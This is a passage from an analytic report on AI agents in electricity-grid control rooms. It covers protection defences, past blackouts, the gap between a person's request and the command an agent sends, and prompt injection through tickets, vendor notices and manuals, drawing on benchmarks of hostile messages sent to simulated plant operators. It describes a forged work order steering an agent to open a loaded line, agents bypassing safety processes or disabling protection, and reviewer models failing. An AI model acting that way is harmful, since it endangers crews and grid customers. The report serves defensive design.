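5. Select-before-operate ensures that a command reaches the device the sender selected.
6. Every dangerous command will run into at least one of these defences.

The claims about individual defences are roughly right, with exceptions. The claim that together they cover every dangerous command is wrong.

Relays detect the electrical signs of a fault. If an agent re-energizes a transformer with a burned winding, relays will trip it again and limit the damage. But they can't detect that an agent has opened a healthy line by mistake, because the current drops to zero just as it does when an operator opens the line on purpose. In the three-line example, a relay might eventually trip the last line for overload, which would protect the conductor but black out the city.

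Relays can also act on bad measurements. In Puerto Rico, protection cleared the original cable fault in 97 milliseconds, but loose and corroded earth connections then gave the relays false readings of zero volts for about two seconds. A distance relay divides voltage by current, so zero volts at a normal current gives zero ohms, which indicates a fault right beside the substation. This is probably why the four healthy lines tripped.

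An interlock is wiring or software that permits an operation only in certain states. A typical one prevents anyone from opening a disconnect while the breaker in series with it is closed, or from closing a breaker onto a closed earthing switch. It would stop the draft switching order that left breaker 22 closed, as long as its designers had included both breakers that feed line 2. It wouldn't detect earths that a crew had clamped on by hand, because these have no position sensor. It also wouldn't prevent an agent from opening breaker 23 for an overdue inspection, since opening a breaker under load is a normal operation.

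Another device, the synchro-check relay, blocks a breaker from closing if the two sides are too far out of step, which protects well against one of the worst wrong commands. It can also slow recovery, and in Puerto Rico it blocked operators from reclosing breakers on lines that had no fault. Someone under pressure to restore power may be tempted to bypass the relay. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance discussed earlier, cites safety-process bypasses as an example of the risks AI can bring to these systems.

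When a technician turns the local/remote switch on a breaker's cabinet to "local", the breaker ignores commands from the control room, and an agent can't turn the hand-operated switch back. This protects a technician working on the breaker, but only if they remember to use the switch. A crew on a tower 30 kilometres away usually depends on tags and locks instead.

A SCADA tag blocks commands only if somebody has placed it on the right device and the agent cannot bypass the tagging software. Tags also cover only the equipment that needed protecting for the job. Breaker 23 has no tag because nobody working on line 2 needs it to stay in a particular position.

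With select-before-operate, SCADA first sends a message selecting a device. The device confirms the selection, and SCADA then has a few seconds to send the command. The extra step guards against garbled messages and gives a person who clicked on the wrong symbol a chance to notice. But an agent that has settled on the wrong breaker will select it, get a correct confirmation and operate it.

None of these defences would stop an agent from opening a healthy line that the grid needs. The line has no fault and no tag, its breaker is in remote mode, the operation is allowed, and the right device has confirmed it. A command that cuts off a town could pass the same checks. To catch either command, somebody would have to check its effect on the whole grid before releasing it.

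The defences are still valuable, and they work best against commands that leave a person no time to react, such as closing onto a fault or connecting two parts of the grid out of step. An overload usually develops over minutes, so an operator who sees it has a chance to correct it, but a smaller one if the agent acts quickly. CISA warns that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly. An agent could open three lines in a minute, and each command could pass every check.

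### Florida, 26 February 2008

All these defences can fail if someone switches off the protection behind them. In Florida in 2008, an engineer did this while testing a faulty switch, and about 950,000 customer accounts lost power. FRCC (2008), the official report by the Florida Reliability Coordinating Council, explains the technical causes. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009) gives the facts that the regulators and the utility, Florida Power & Light, later agreed on, including who knew what.

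The switch connected a shunt reactor, which helps control voltage, to a 138-kilovolt busbar at the Flagami substation in western Miami. It had a gas-filled bottle that breaks the current, in series with a slower disconnect in open air. Dispatchers tried to open it on 23 and 24 February, and each time a lockout relay tripped a breaker. The utility reset the relays and tagged the switch "emergency use only".

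A connecting rod inside the bottle had failed, and the contacts had fused shut. Nobody knew this yet, but the relay may well have been responding correctly to the defect on both days. When the engineer arrived on 26 February, he checked the bottle's indicator, which was supposed to show whether it had enough gas. The indicator had also failed and wrongly showed that gas was present. FRCC thinks a correct reading would probably have stopped the work.

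The engineer disabled both the main protection and the breaker-failure backup so that he could time the switch as it opened. The reactor then stayed live without either for about 37 minutes. The engineer told the dispatcher that he had disabled the main protection but didn't mention the backup, and the dispatcher didn't understand that any protection was off. The system operator, who supervised the dispatchers, didn't know that either was off, and his monitoring equipment gave him no warning.

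The dispatcher opened the switch at the engineer's request. The bottle couldn't break the current, so the disconnect opened under load and drew an arc. According to FERC, the arc lasted 17 to 19 seconds and spread to the switch of the neighbouring reactor, where it became a fault on all three phases. The local protection was off, so relays at other substations had to clear the fault, which took about 1.7 seconds. Nine of those relays tripped on their delayed setting for distant faults. The relays at three more line ends didn't trip, so others even further away had to act.

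The long fault pulled the voltage around Miami so low that nearby generators couldn't deliver their power, and they sped up. The frequency rose, then dropped far enough for automatic equipment to disconnect about 2,300 megawatts of customer load. In total, 22 lines opened and about 4,300 megawatts of generation tripped, including two nuclear units. FRCC found that the line protection that cleared the fault had worked as designed, and that disconnecting customers appears to have prevented a wider blackout. All customers with firm supply had power again within three hours.

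Florida Power & Light at first put most of the blame on the engineer. *Florida Outage* (T&D World, 2008) reports the company's preliminary finding that he had disabled both levels of protection without authorization and against its standard procedures. FRCC agreed that he went against documented practice, but also found that the company lacked adequate procedures for supervisors or system operators to approve such work. The company accepted a $25 million penalty without admitting to violating any reliability standards.

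The dispatcher sent the command the engineer asked for to the switch the engineer meant. An agent in the dispatcher's place would probably have done the same. It could have asked why a switch tagged for emergencies only was about to be opened, but the alarm system wouldn't have shown that the protection was off. FRCC says that there is no practical way to monitor every trip circuit that includes test switches. Neither an agent nor a program that checks its commands can therefore take the absence of an alarm as proof that protection is working, so somebody has to ask the person on site whether it is on before an operation like this.

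An agent could also make the engineer's mistake. If a relay keeps tripping during a test, disabling it is an obvious way to finish the job, so the agent shouldn't have any function that takes protection out of service.

### Has a utility's own agent caused an incident?

Two searches of news coverage, one going back to June 2026 and the other to mid-October, found no physical incident publicly attributed to a utility's own agent. The searches didn't cover incident databases or regulators' files, either of which could easily contain a case that hasn't reached the news.

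The closest such claim concerned other industries. In November 2026, Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security secretary, said that AI had probably caused a series of outages affecting flights, banking and office software. *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that he was relying on an unnamed person in the technology industry, and that an old router appears to have caused the halt to US flights. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, likewise attributes the disruption to a faulty router and separate software bugs. Neither report describes a power-system failure.

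Agents have caused serious incidents elsewhere. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that such events were "so far" occurring in cyberspace.

The lack of known cases on power systems is only weak evidence that agents are safe there. The agents that utilities have described publicly mostly read data and make recommendations, so they have had few chances to send a wrong command. If an operator followed bad advice and opened the wrong breaker, investigators might well record it as operator error. To find out whether an agent contributed, they would need a record of what it recommended and what the operator saw before acting.

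## Why intent and executed action come apart

People ask for results, such as a transformer out of service by two o'clock, but SCADA accepts only commands, such as "open breaker 41". Operators translate requests into commands all day, often without noticing. When an agent does the translating, the request goes through several steps, and part of what the person wanted can get lost at each one.

### From a request to its effect

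Suppose Cedar substation has two identical transformers that share the load, and either could carry all of it. A supervisor types, "Transformer 1 is running warm. Take it out so the crew can change the fans, but wait until the steelworks has finished its melt."

The supervisor assumes, without saying so in the request, that transformer 2 will stay in service, that no customer will lose power, and that somebody will call the crew if the job is delayed. A colleague at the next desk would assume the same.

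The agent then has to interpret the request, often by turning it into a few fields such as equipment, action and time. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that extracts the location, capacity and resource type from requests to connect new equipment to the grid, because simulation software needs those values. That agent is a study tool and doesn't control equipment, but an agent for switching could work the same way. If it has a field for a clock time but none for a condition such as "after the melt", it has to guess a time or drop the condition.

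*PFAgent* (2026) warns that general-purpose models "silently alter network specifications" even when they write code for a simple power-flow calculation. The engineer who asked for the calculation then gets a clean result for a slightly different network and may not notice the change.

Next, the agent chooses a plan. It could open transformer 1's breakers, or first move some load to a neighbouring substation to give transformer 2 more margin. On a hot afternoon the supervisor might well want the extra margin, but the request doesn't include it.

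The agent then turns the plan into commands with device numbers. If transformer 1 has breaker 41 and transformer 2 has breaker 42, one wrong digit produces a valid command for the wrong transformer.

Finally, even a correct command can fail to have its intended effect. The breaker may stick, or power may take an unexpected path because a line elsewhere tripped a minute earlier.

For planned work, utilities spread these steps over several days and several people, which gives them chances to notice a mistake. An agent can get from the request to the command in seconds. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey agents that run computer networks and IT services. They point out that such agents interpret information and act on it in one flow, so an unclear manual or a misunderstood dashboard can lead directly to a change in a running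 system. None of the 13 operational systems they examined came with a test of the complete chain from proposal through independent verification to execution and rollback. Power systems need such a test even more, since rolling back a command there doesn't always undo the harm.

### Four tests for a command

A command can be right or wrong in at least four ways, and a utility needs a different kind of evidence for each.

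- Format: the message follows the rules of the control system, names a device that exists and requests an operation that the device supports.
- Authorization: the utility's rules allow this sender to give this command to this device now. The rules include account rights, hold tags and, for planned work, an approved switching order.
- Physical: with the grid in its present state, the command won't overload equipment, remove N-1 security, or energize anything that has earths on it or people working on it.
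- Intent: if the person who made the request saw the exact command and everything it would do, they would agree that this was what they wanted.

*TwinGridShield* (2026) explains why checking a command's format and authorization isn't enough to establish that it is safe under current grid conditions. An agent can produce a well-formed command to open a line, change a generator's output or cut off load without recognizing that it would overload equipment, isolate part of the grid or interrupt a critical service. The paper calls this "action blindness".

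A command can pass any three of the tests and fail the other one. The cases below are invented, except for the last.

| Case | Format | Authorization | Physical | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses the right breaker but types its name in a field that accepts only numbers | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent sends the right command from a read-only account | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
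| A supervisor knowingly overloads a line for ten minutes to keep a hospital supplied | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The agent opens breaker 42 instead of its twin, breaker 41, and the approved switching order contains the same mistake | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A supervisor asks for less load on a line, and an agent with the right to cut load disconnects 20 megawatts of customers | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
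| Dispatchers connect two busbars to relieve a line, and the line's load rises (Germany, 2006) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The twin breakers are the hardest case for software. Because the two transformers are identical and share the load, opening either breaker results in almost the same flows on the grid. A power-flow program can confirm that opening breaker 42 is harmless to the grid, but its result for breaker 41 would look the same. The danger comes later, when the crew arrives at transformer 1 and it is still live. They should test for voltage before they touch anything, but that test may be the only safeguard left.

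If the switching order listed breaker 41 and the command was for breaker 42, software could compare the two and block the command. This works only if somebody has already translated the supervisor's intent into the correct breaker number. If the same agent drafted both the order and the command, both may contain the same wrong number.

An agent could easily choose the unwanted power cut too. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an experiment with 39 failures on simulated networks with 14, 30 or 57 connection points. In one version, a language model had one attempt to repair the network. It returned a structured action with a reason, and other software validated the action, applied it and ran a power-flow calculation. The available actions included cutting load and scaling all loads at once. Lower demand relieves most overloads, so an action that cuts every customer's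 supply by a tenth could do well on the format and physical tests. That is reasonable in a simulation, but in a real city somebody would want to decide whether the overload justified it.

### Why software can't fully check intent

Programs can apply the format, authorization and physical tests reasonably well, given good data. The argument that they can't do the same for intent goes like this:

1. To apply the intent test, a checker needs to know what the requester meant.
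2. People write down only part of what they mean.
3. A checker that works out the rest by interpreting language can misread it, as the agent did.
4. A checker that ignores the language can apply only the format, authorization and physical tests.
5. So automatic checks can narrow the gap between intent and action, but they can't close it.

The argument is basically sound but easy to overstate, because much of what people mean is the same for every request. Nobody who asks for a transformer outage wants to energize an earthed line or black out a hospital. A utility can write such wishes down once and check every command against them, which would catch many of the worst commands without any information about the particular request. The check would not cover details specific to one job, such as which of two transformers the crew will work on or what the steelworks is doing.

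Switching orders already use a small, fixed vocabulary. "Open breaker 41 at Cedar" can be read in only one way, though a fixed vocabulary may not solve the problem of unwritten meaning. Researchers can restrict a model in the same way. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026), for example, has a model write switching plans in a fixed grammar that other software can easily parse and verify.

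Restricted language removes most of the doubt about what action each line of an order requires, but it doesn't show that the line belongs in the order. "Open breaker 42 at Cedar" is clear but wrong for this job. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly argue that structured messages between agents mainly constrain syntax, not whether the content is valid.

Fixed vocabulary helps most with planned work, where engineers have already written and checked the order. During incident triage there may be no order yet, so the agent has to compose one from alarms, a phone call and the last shift's notes. Bilal and colleagues note that much of the important context in IT operations is in work orders, manuals and handover notes, and control rooms are probably similar. The agent has to interpret all of this before it can write anything in the fixed vocabulary.

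It is better for the supervisor who made the request to confirm the exact command than to confirm the request. For example, a supervisor who wants transformer 1's breaker opened sees "open breaker 42", remembers that transformer 1 has breaker 41, and refuses. This can catch a mistake that no program could find, because the supervisor compares the command with what they intended.

Before confirming a command, the supervisor has to work out the purpose from the command itself, which is easy for one familiar breaker but hard for forty operations at a substation they have never visited. The prompt could help by describing the result, such as "transformer 2 off, transformer 1 stays live, crew booked on transformer 1". This wouldn't ensure that supervisors read the prompt carefully, and even one who does may confirm a command that doesn't do what they expect, as the German dispatchers' choice shows.

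Another option is to have a second language model compare the request with the command. Suppose an agent misreads 20 requests out of 1,000, and the second model catches 90% of misreadings. If the two models' mistakes are independent, only 2 misread requests get through. But suppose half of the 20 contain wording that tends to mislead both models, and the second model catches only 1 of those 10 and 9 of the other 10. Then 10 misread requests get through instead of the 2 the utility expected.

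These numbers are made up, but shared mistakes are a real concern. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that when one language model evaluates another's work, it may reinforce wrong judgments. Text planted in a ticket could also mislead both models at once.

Software that works only from structured records avoids misreading prose. If the crew's booking names transformer 1 but the command opens transformer 2's breaker, the software could block the command. Utilities should have this check, which would catch the twin-breaker mistake whenever the booking is right. But it can only enforce what somebody has entered in a field, so it would miss a breach of the steelworks condition unless somebody had entered that condition too.

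### People have the same gap

The grid keeps running even though people misunderstand each other's requests every day, partly because control-room staff share years of training, carry out planned switching slowly and can phone someone to ask. N-1 security also lets the grid survive many single mistakes, provided someone corrects each one before the next failure.

An agent can ask questions too, and it might misunderstand a smaller share of requests than a tired operator. But if it makes half as many mistakes per request and handles ten times as many requests in a shift, the grid is exposed to five times as many mistakes.

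So a utility can't get a guarantee from automatic checks alone, though the argument doesn't establish that agents are more dangerous than people. How much this matters depends on the command. If an agent requests one current reading over a fast link, the format and authorization tests would catch almost anything that could go wrong. But if it opens a breaker so that a crew can start work, the crew's safety may depend on a detail that only the requester knows.

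### When every step is allowed but the total isn't

Agents rarely send just one command. *PowerDAG* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which each result informs the next step. The agent in *Grid-Mind* can chain up to five tool calls in reply to one message. A checker that evaluates each call separately may approve all of them and miss their combined effect.

Suppose a utility lets an agent move up to 10 megawatts of load at a time from one substation to another without approval. A transformer at Birch substation is rated for 200 megawatts and carries 90. In one afternoon, the agent makes eight 10-megawatt moves to Birch to relieve Cedar substation, raising the Birch transformer's load to 170 megawatts. Every move is within the limit and passes the physical test at the time. By six in the evening, demand has risen by a quarter, and the transformer has to carry about 212 megawatts, more than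 its rating.

None of the agent's eight commands broke a rule, and each stayed within the utility's 10-megawatt limit as written. Together, though, they added up to a move of 80 megawatts, which nobody had approved. Whoever set the limit presumably wanted to keep the agent's changes small.

The utility could fix this by keeping a running total and checking each move against the evening forecast. That works for quantities somebody thought to add up, but other combinations are harder to foresee. An agent might silence a chattering gas-pressure alarm on a breaker at ten o'clock, move load onto that breaker's line at eleven, and switch off reclosing on the parallel line at noon because a crew has asked for it. Each action can be sensible on its own, but together they leave the system relying heavily on a breaker whose alarm the agent has silenced. With 50 kinds of operation there are 1,225 possible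 pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, before accounting for their order or the equipment involved.

Checking the whole plan in advance is more reliable, and it suits a switching order because somebody writes the complete list before anyone releases a command. The checker has to examine the state after every step, not just the last one. Bilal and colleagues note that in computer networks, finding a good new configuration is easier than reaching it without causing a temporary violation. The draft order for line 2 had the same flaw, because its final switch positions were safe but it opened the disconnect under load.

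A triage agent often has no complete plan for a person to check. In an example from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, an agent disconnects a line on a simulated network and runs a power flow. In the next round it finds that the voltage is too high at two points and lowers the generators' settings. A person who approved the disconnection couldn't have approved the change to the generators at the same time, because nobody had yet seen the high voltage. A utility could make the agent stop for approval whenever its plan changes, but the agent would then lose some of the speed that made it attractive.

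Several agents can create the same problem together. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that each agent may look reasonable in isolation while the group behaves unsafely. They also find that developers of power-system agents often check whether a result is feasible without proving that the agent can't take an unsafe action on the way to it.

### Northern Germany, 4 November 2006

On the evening of the European disturbance, the dispatchers at E.ON Netz understood their goal and gave exactly the commands they intended. They opened a double-circuit line so that a ship could pass, and later connected two busbars to relieve another line. UCTE's *Final Report* shows how the results still differed from what they wanted.

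The shipyard had asked in September for the line to be switched off from 01:00 on 5 November. E.ON's study found no breach of N-1 security. RWE and the Dutch grid operator TenneT found that their own grids would be heavily loaded but secure. As part of the original plan, TenneT and E.ON also agreed to limit power trading by reducing the cross-border transmission capacity between them by 350 megawatts from midnight until 06:00.

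Around noon on 3 November, the shipyard asked to start three hours earlier. E.ON provisionally agreed, but the capacity reduction couldn't also be brought forward, because the capacity for that evening was already firm under the auction rules. The line, the ship and the purpose were the same, so an agent asked to "bring the outage forward by three hours" could easily have changed the start time and treated the rest of the plan as still valid.

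The UCTE report is inconsistent about what E.ON checked at this point. Its account of the planning mentions a new analysis that found no N-1 violation, but its chapter on causes describes only an empirical evaluation without a contingency analysis. At 19:00 on the 4th, less than three hours before it opened the line, E.ON told its neighbours about the new time.

The companies also had different relay settings at the two ends of the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line, which connects their grids. E.ON's end would trip at 3,000 amperes and RWE's at 2,100. E.ON's dispatchers didn't account for the lower setting in their assessment, although it existed in writing. E.ON said that they didn't know about it. RWE said that it had supplied its settings to E.ON, with the last update in 2003, and had mentioned them again by phone that evening.

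A physical test would also have needed the correct current limit. UCTE's simulations show that, after the switching, losing either of two other lines would have pushed the current on the connecting line past 2,100 amperes and tripped it at once. Software that used only E.ON's settings might have treated the same current as tolerable, because E.ON accepted up to 2,550 amperes for an hour.

When RWE asked for urgent action, German rules required dispatchers to try switching measures, which cost nothing, before they paid power plants to change their output. Changing the output would also have taken at least 15 minutes. At 22:10:11, E.ON's dispatchers connected the two busbars at Landesbergen. According to UCTE's later simulation, this raised the current on the line by 67 amperes instead of lowering it by the expected 80. The line tripped two seconds later, and the grid had split about 15 seconds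 after that.

Connecting two busbars gives power a new path between the lines on either side. The flows in the surrounding network determine whether a particular line then carries more or less power, and even experienced dispatchers can misjudge which will happen. This is a good reason to use automatic checks, because a power-flow program with current data could probably have caught the error without any information about why the dispatchers wanted to connect the busbars.

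Blocking the command might not have prevented the blackout. UCTE concludes that the connection "cannot be considered as a cause" because the grid was already insecure. The flow on the line had risen by about 130 megawatts in the previous eight minutes for ordinary reasons, mainly changes in power exchanges, and might have reached the trip setting anyway. Connecting the busbars is still a precedent for an action that had the opposite of its intended effect.

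The events of that evening also show how steps that are each permitted can be dangerous in combination. Construction work had split the busbars at another E.ON substation, Borken, so power couldn't flow through it from east to west, which UCTE calls an unfavourable factor. RWE ran an N-1 calculation just before the line opened and found its own grid secure, but it didn't simulate failures inside E.ON's grid, and no UCTE rule defined how much of a neighbour's grid to include. Every company could have been right about its own network while the combined network was insecure.

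During the recovery, some local distribution companies reconnected customers without coordinating with the transmission operators, while the frequency was still well below 50 hertz. National rules allowed this in some cases. The extra demand worsened the power shortage and prolonged the restoration.

UCTE recommended regular N-1 simulations, linked to the alarm system and including failures in neighbouring grids, and numerical checks of planned remedies. Given the real flows and the correct relay settings, a simulation like this would probably have shown the danger of the earlier outage, even if the software had no record of the agreement to reduce capacity. It would not have helped with the twin transformers at Cedar, because the right and wrong commands produce the same flows there.

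## Instructions hidden in alarms, tickets and manuals

The supervisor at Cedar addressed a request to the agent. A triage agent also reads much text that nobody wrote for it, such as operators' notes on alarms, maintenance tickets, vendors' notices and switching procedures. Much of this text contains instructions, and prompt injection occurs when the agent mistakes one of them for an instruction to itself.

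Suppose an operator asks why breaker 12 tripped. Ordinary software collects the developer's standing instructions, the operator's question, the alarm list and three tickets that mention breaker 12, and joins them into one text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The word "open" starts out as the same list whether it came from the operator or from a contractor's ticket. Developers can label the tickets as information and train the model to respect the labels. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such labels are useful but don't create a hard security boundary.

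*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that by sending their own command and the form's contents to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C, the article's author and the centre's technical director for platforms research, adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

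Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a mathematical argument for a similar conclusion. They consider an ideal observer who looks at the model's internal numbers for one item of text and guesses whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted items are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

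½ × (1 − D),

where D measures how different the two kinds of text look inside the model, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If D is 0.98, the observer is still wrong 1% of the time.

The two kinds clearly overlap for single words, since operators and contractors both write "open". Words in context matter more, but Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap and don't measure it. Their argument is a good reason to distrust any guarantee of perfect separation, but it doesn't predict how often a well-trained model would make mistakes. It also doesn't apply to ordinary software outside the model that decides whether a command may be sent.

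### Hostile, misdirected and outdated instructions

An attacker may be able to write in a ticket without access to SCADA. In an example from *TwinGridShield*, an attacker alters a work order to instruct the agent to open a heavily loaded line, supposedly to clear a diagnostic code. This fits the definition of indirect prompt injection in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), in which instructions in outside material influence an agent even though their source has no authority to direct it.

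An honest instruction meant for someone else can have the same effect. Suppose a vendor writes "restart the communication module after the update" in a notice for an on-site technician working with the line out of service. An agent that finds the notice while investigating a communication alarm might restart the module while the line is carrying power, much as technicians in Chile tried to resynchronise a relay channel on a loaded line. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) uses the term "unintentional prompt injection" for cases without an attacker.

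An agent may be right to treat a procedure as an instruction even when the procedure is outdated. Suppose the procedure for isolating transformer 3 lists only breaker 31. A contractor has since added a second connection through breaker 32, but the old procedure is still in the document store. The utility's own engineers wrote it for whoever isolates the transformer. An agent that follows it exactly will leave the transformer live.

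These cases need different remedies. Checking who wrote a document can expose a forged work order, but the vendor's notice and the old procedure are genuine and would pass the check. Deleting old versions would remove the old procedure but not the forged work order. For the vendor's notice, the agent has to work out who was supposed to read it and under what conditions, and it can get this wrong for the same reasons that it can misread a genuine alarm.

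The agent's job includes following switching orders, which are documents full of instructions, so a developer can't prevent all of this by telling it never to follow instructions it finds in documents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a more flexible scheme in which the agent trusts the developer's instructions most, the user's less and text from tools least. In a control room, the agent would probably fetch an approved switching order with a tool, so it would trust the order no more than a contractor's comment.

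*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that any subtler policy has to find the instructions in the data and then decide which ones to follow. Even perfectly separating instructions from data wouldn't stop false information from misleading an agent. A ticket that wrongly records breaker 12 as tested contains no instruction, but it could still lead the agent to recommend closing the breaker.

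Imperfect defences probably help more against stray instructions in honest text than against attacks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* warns that an attacker can search for the cases where a defence that works only most of the time fails. The vendor who wrote the notice isn't looking for those cases, so a model that ignores 99 out of 100 stray instructions would remove most of the accidental risk.

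*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences against such instructions in computer-network maintenance. Three small models were each given 80 jobs in which a ticket, alert or similar text contained a hostile instruction. With no defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of the 240 runs. Marking the untrusted text reduced that rate to 18.3%. Using a second language-model call to judge the proposed action, without showing it the untrusted text, reduced the rate to 10%. Software that checked each action against trusted approval records blocked every unsafe action and still allowed the approved changes, assuming that the attacker couldn't alter the records.

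The models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones may be better at resisting hidden instructions. Shayoni and colleagues also mention outdated runbooks and careless authors, but all their scenarios are attacks, so the results don't show how often models follow honest instructions meant for someone else.

David C suggests limiting the damage by reducing a model's privileges, when it processes text from someone, to those of that person. A contractor can write a ticket but can't open a breaker, so an agent that has read the ticket shouldn't be able to open one either. If a utility applied this rule strictly, a triage agent would rarely have any control rights, because much of its work is reading other people's notes.

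CISA and its partners list prompt injection among the risks of AI in operational technology. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It is about IT systems, but interpreting protection alarms is hard to call low-risk. Even without control rights, an agent can still turn a line in a ticket into a recommendation, and an operator may see the recommendation without seeing the ticket.

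### NRT-Bench: a simulated nuclear control room

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (June 2026) sent hostile messages to a team of model-run operators in a simulated nuclear power plant. In each run, one model plays all five roles: a senior operator in command, two operators who control the reactor and the turbine, a field operator who does minor jobs, and a safety adviser who reviews decisions.

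The simulator tracks 14 readings, such as pressure and temperature, and updates them by fixed rules. It uses these readings and the state of the equipment to classify each of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core and containing radioactivity, as intact, degraded or lost. The run ends if the plant loses any of these functions, which the researchers count as harm. This measure is more objective than asking another language model whether a reply looked dangerous.

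Hostile messages can arrive through four channels:

- outsiders, who send regulatory notices or work requests
- people posing as managers or maintenance staff
- vendors' advisories and draft changes to procedures
- a compromised assistant program that the operators may consult.

The vendor channel most closely resembles the notices and manuals that a grid agent would read. A session can contain up to ten messages. Fixed rules set how much authority each action requires, and a rule-based program stands in for the human who would approve the more serious actions.

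A language model wrote the attacks, adapting each message to the team's previous response. The researchers then replayed 149 recorded sessions, unchanged, to four models.

| Model | Sessions in which the plant lost a safety function | Share of the 149 | Sessions that defeated only this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |
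| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |

Fifty sessions, or about a third, defeated at least one model. None defeated all four.

A determined attacker could probably succeed more often than these rates suggest. A separate experiment used new attacks for each model, with about 574 sessions per model. The plant lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions with GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers filtered the sessions they later replayed. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did best of the four models in the replay and worse than GPT-5.4-mini against the new attacks, so a utility shouldn't choose a model by its rank on one test.

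The same defence also affected the models differently. With the plant running normally and all ten optional safeguards on, adding the safety adviser reduced GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 20.8% to 1.4%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, Haiku's adviser approved many requests from people falsely claiming authority, but GPT-5.4-mini's adviser rejected the same requests.

Each of these rates comes from 72 sessions. With the adviser, Claude Haiku 4.5's losses rose from 24 to 31, which could easily be chance, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 15 to 1. In the other three settings, the adviser lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's rate. In one of them, an accident with no optional safeguards, GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose from 23.6% to 40.3%. Neither model did consistently better or worse with the adviser, which suggests that a utility has to test a defence with the model it will actually use,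 in emergencies as well as normal operation.

These figures don't estimate the risk on a power grid. The plant is an abstract text simulation, with no lines, crews or hold tags. The replayed attacks were fixed, and the researchers had developed some of them against one model. Because the approver was rule-based, the results don't show whether a tired human would have approved the same action. Lee and colleagues also report no comparison runs without hostile messages. The scenario included a coolant leak in 94 of the 149 sessions, and the plant might have lost a safety function in some of those even without the messages.

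### Would a second model catch the mistake?

Lee and colleagues describe the four models' failures as "nearly disjoint". They calculate that a panel of all four, in which any member could veto an action, would have blocked all 50 harmful sessions, though they call this an upper bound.

Chance alone would produce much the same pattern. If each model failed at its own rate and the failures were unrelated, at least one model would fail in about 55 sessions, and the expected number of sessions in which all four failed would be 0.02. The actual counts were 50 and 0. The published figures also imply that exactly two models failed in 11 sessions and exactly three failed in 2. Counting every pair of models that failed in the same session gives 17 shared failures, compared with about 11 expected if the failures were unrelated. If anything, the models' failures overlapped slightly more than chance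 would predict.

Even so, a second model could be useful. On average, two models both failed on about 3 of the 149 sessions (2%), while a single model failed on 9 to 12%.

It is less clear that the second model has to be a different one. Lee and colleagues ran each model with a single random seed and report no repeats. With another seed, Qwen3.5 might have failed on a different 17 sessions, in which case a second copy of Qwen3.5 might review as well as a different model would. Some results suggest that the models do differ. Gemma 4 lost the plant in 7 of the 18 sessions in which the attacker tried to suppress a pressure alarm, and GPT-5.4-mini lost it in one. When the attacker posed as the plant manager, GPT-5.4-mini lost the plant in 5 of 19 sessions and Gemma 4 in one. But these are among the largest contrasts in a table of nine attack types, so they would probably shrink in a repeat.

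A bigger problem is that none of the four models reviewed another's work. Each ran its own plant, and one that kept its plant safe may never have considered the dangerous action, so its record doesn't show that it would reject the action if another agent proposed it with a plausible reason. The only reviewer was the safety adviser, which used the same model as its team and couldn't veto anything. Averaged over the four settings, it reduced GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 25% to 22% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 39% to 36%. A different model with a veto might do much better, but Lee and colleagues didn't test one.

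A utility could keep a misleading ticket from also affecting the reviewer by giving the reviewer only the operator's request, the present switch positions and the proposed command, much like the second model call in *NetInjectBench*. But the reviewer would then also reject some sensible commands, because it couldn't see the reasons for them in the ticket.

Wrong rejections add up quickly if every model has a veto. If four models each independently reject 5% of good commands, the panel would block 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of them, and operators in a storm would be tempted to switch it off. Blocking a command can also be unsafe, for example when someone has to reduce the load on an overloaded line within minutes. Rather than give each model a veto, a utility would probably do better to have a person look more closely when the models disagree, perhaps by phoning the substation.

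Disagreement between language models is least likely to help with the outdated procedure for transformer 3. The document is genuine and clearly written, so four language models that read it will probably all propose opening breaker 31 and nothing else. Software that ignores the text and tests the command on an up-to-date model of the substation could show that the transformer would still be live after breaker 31 opened.

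## What human approval establishes

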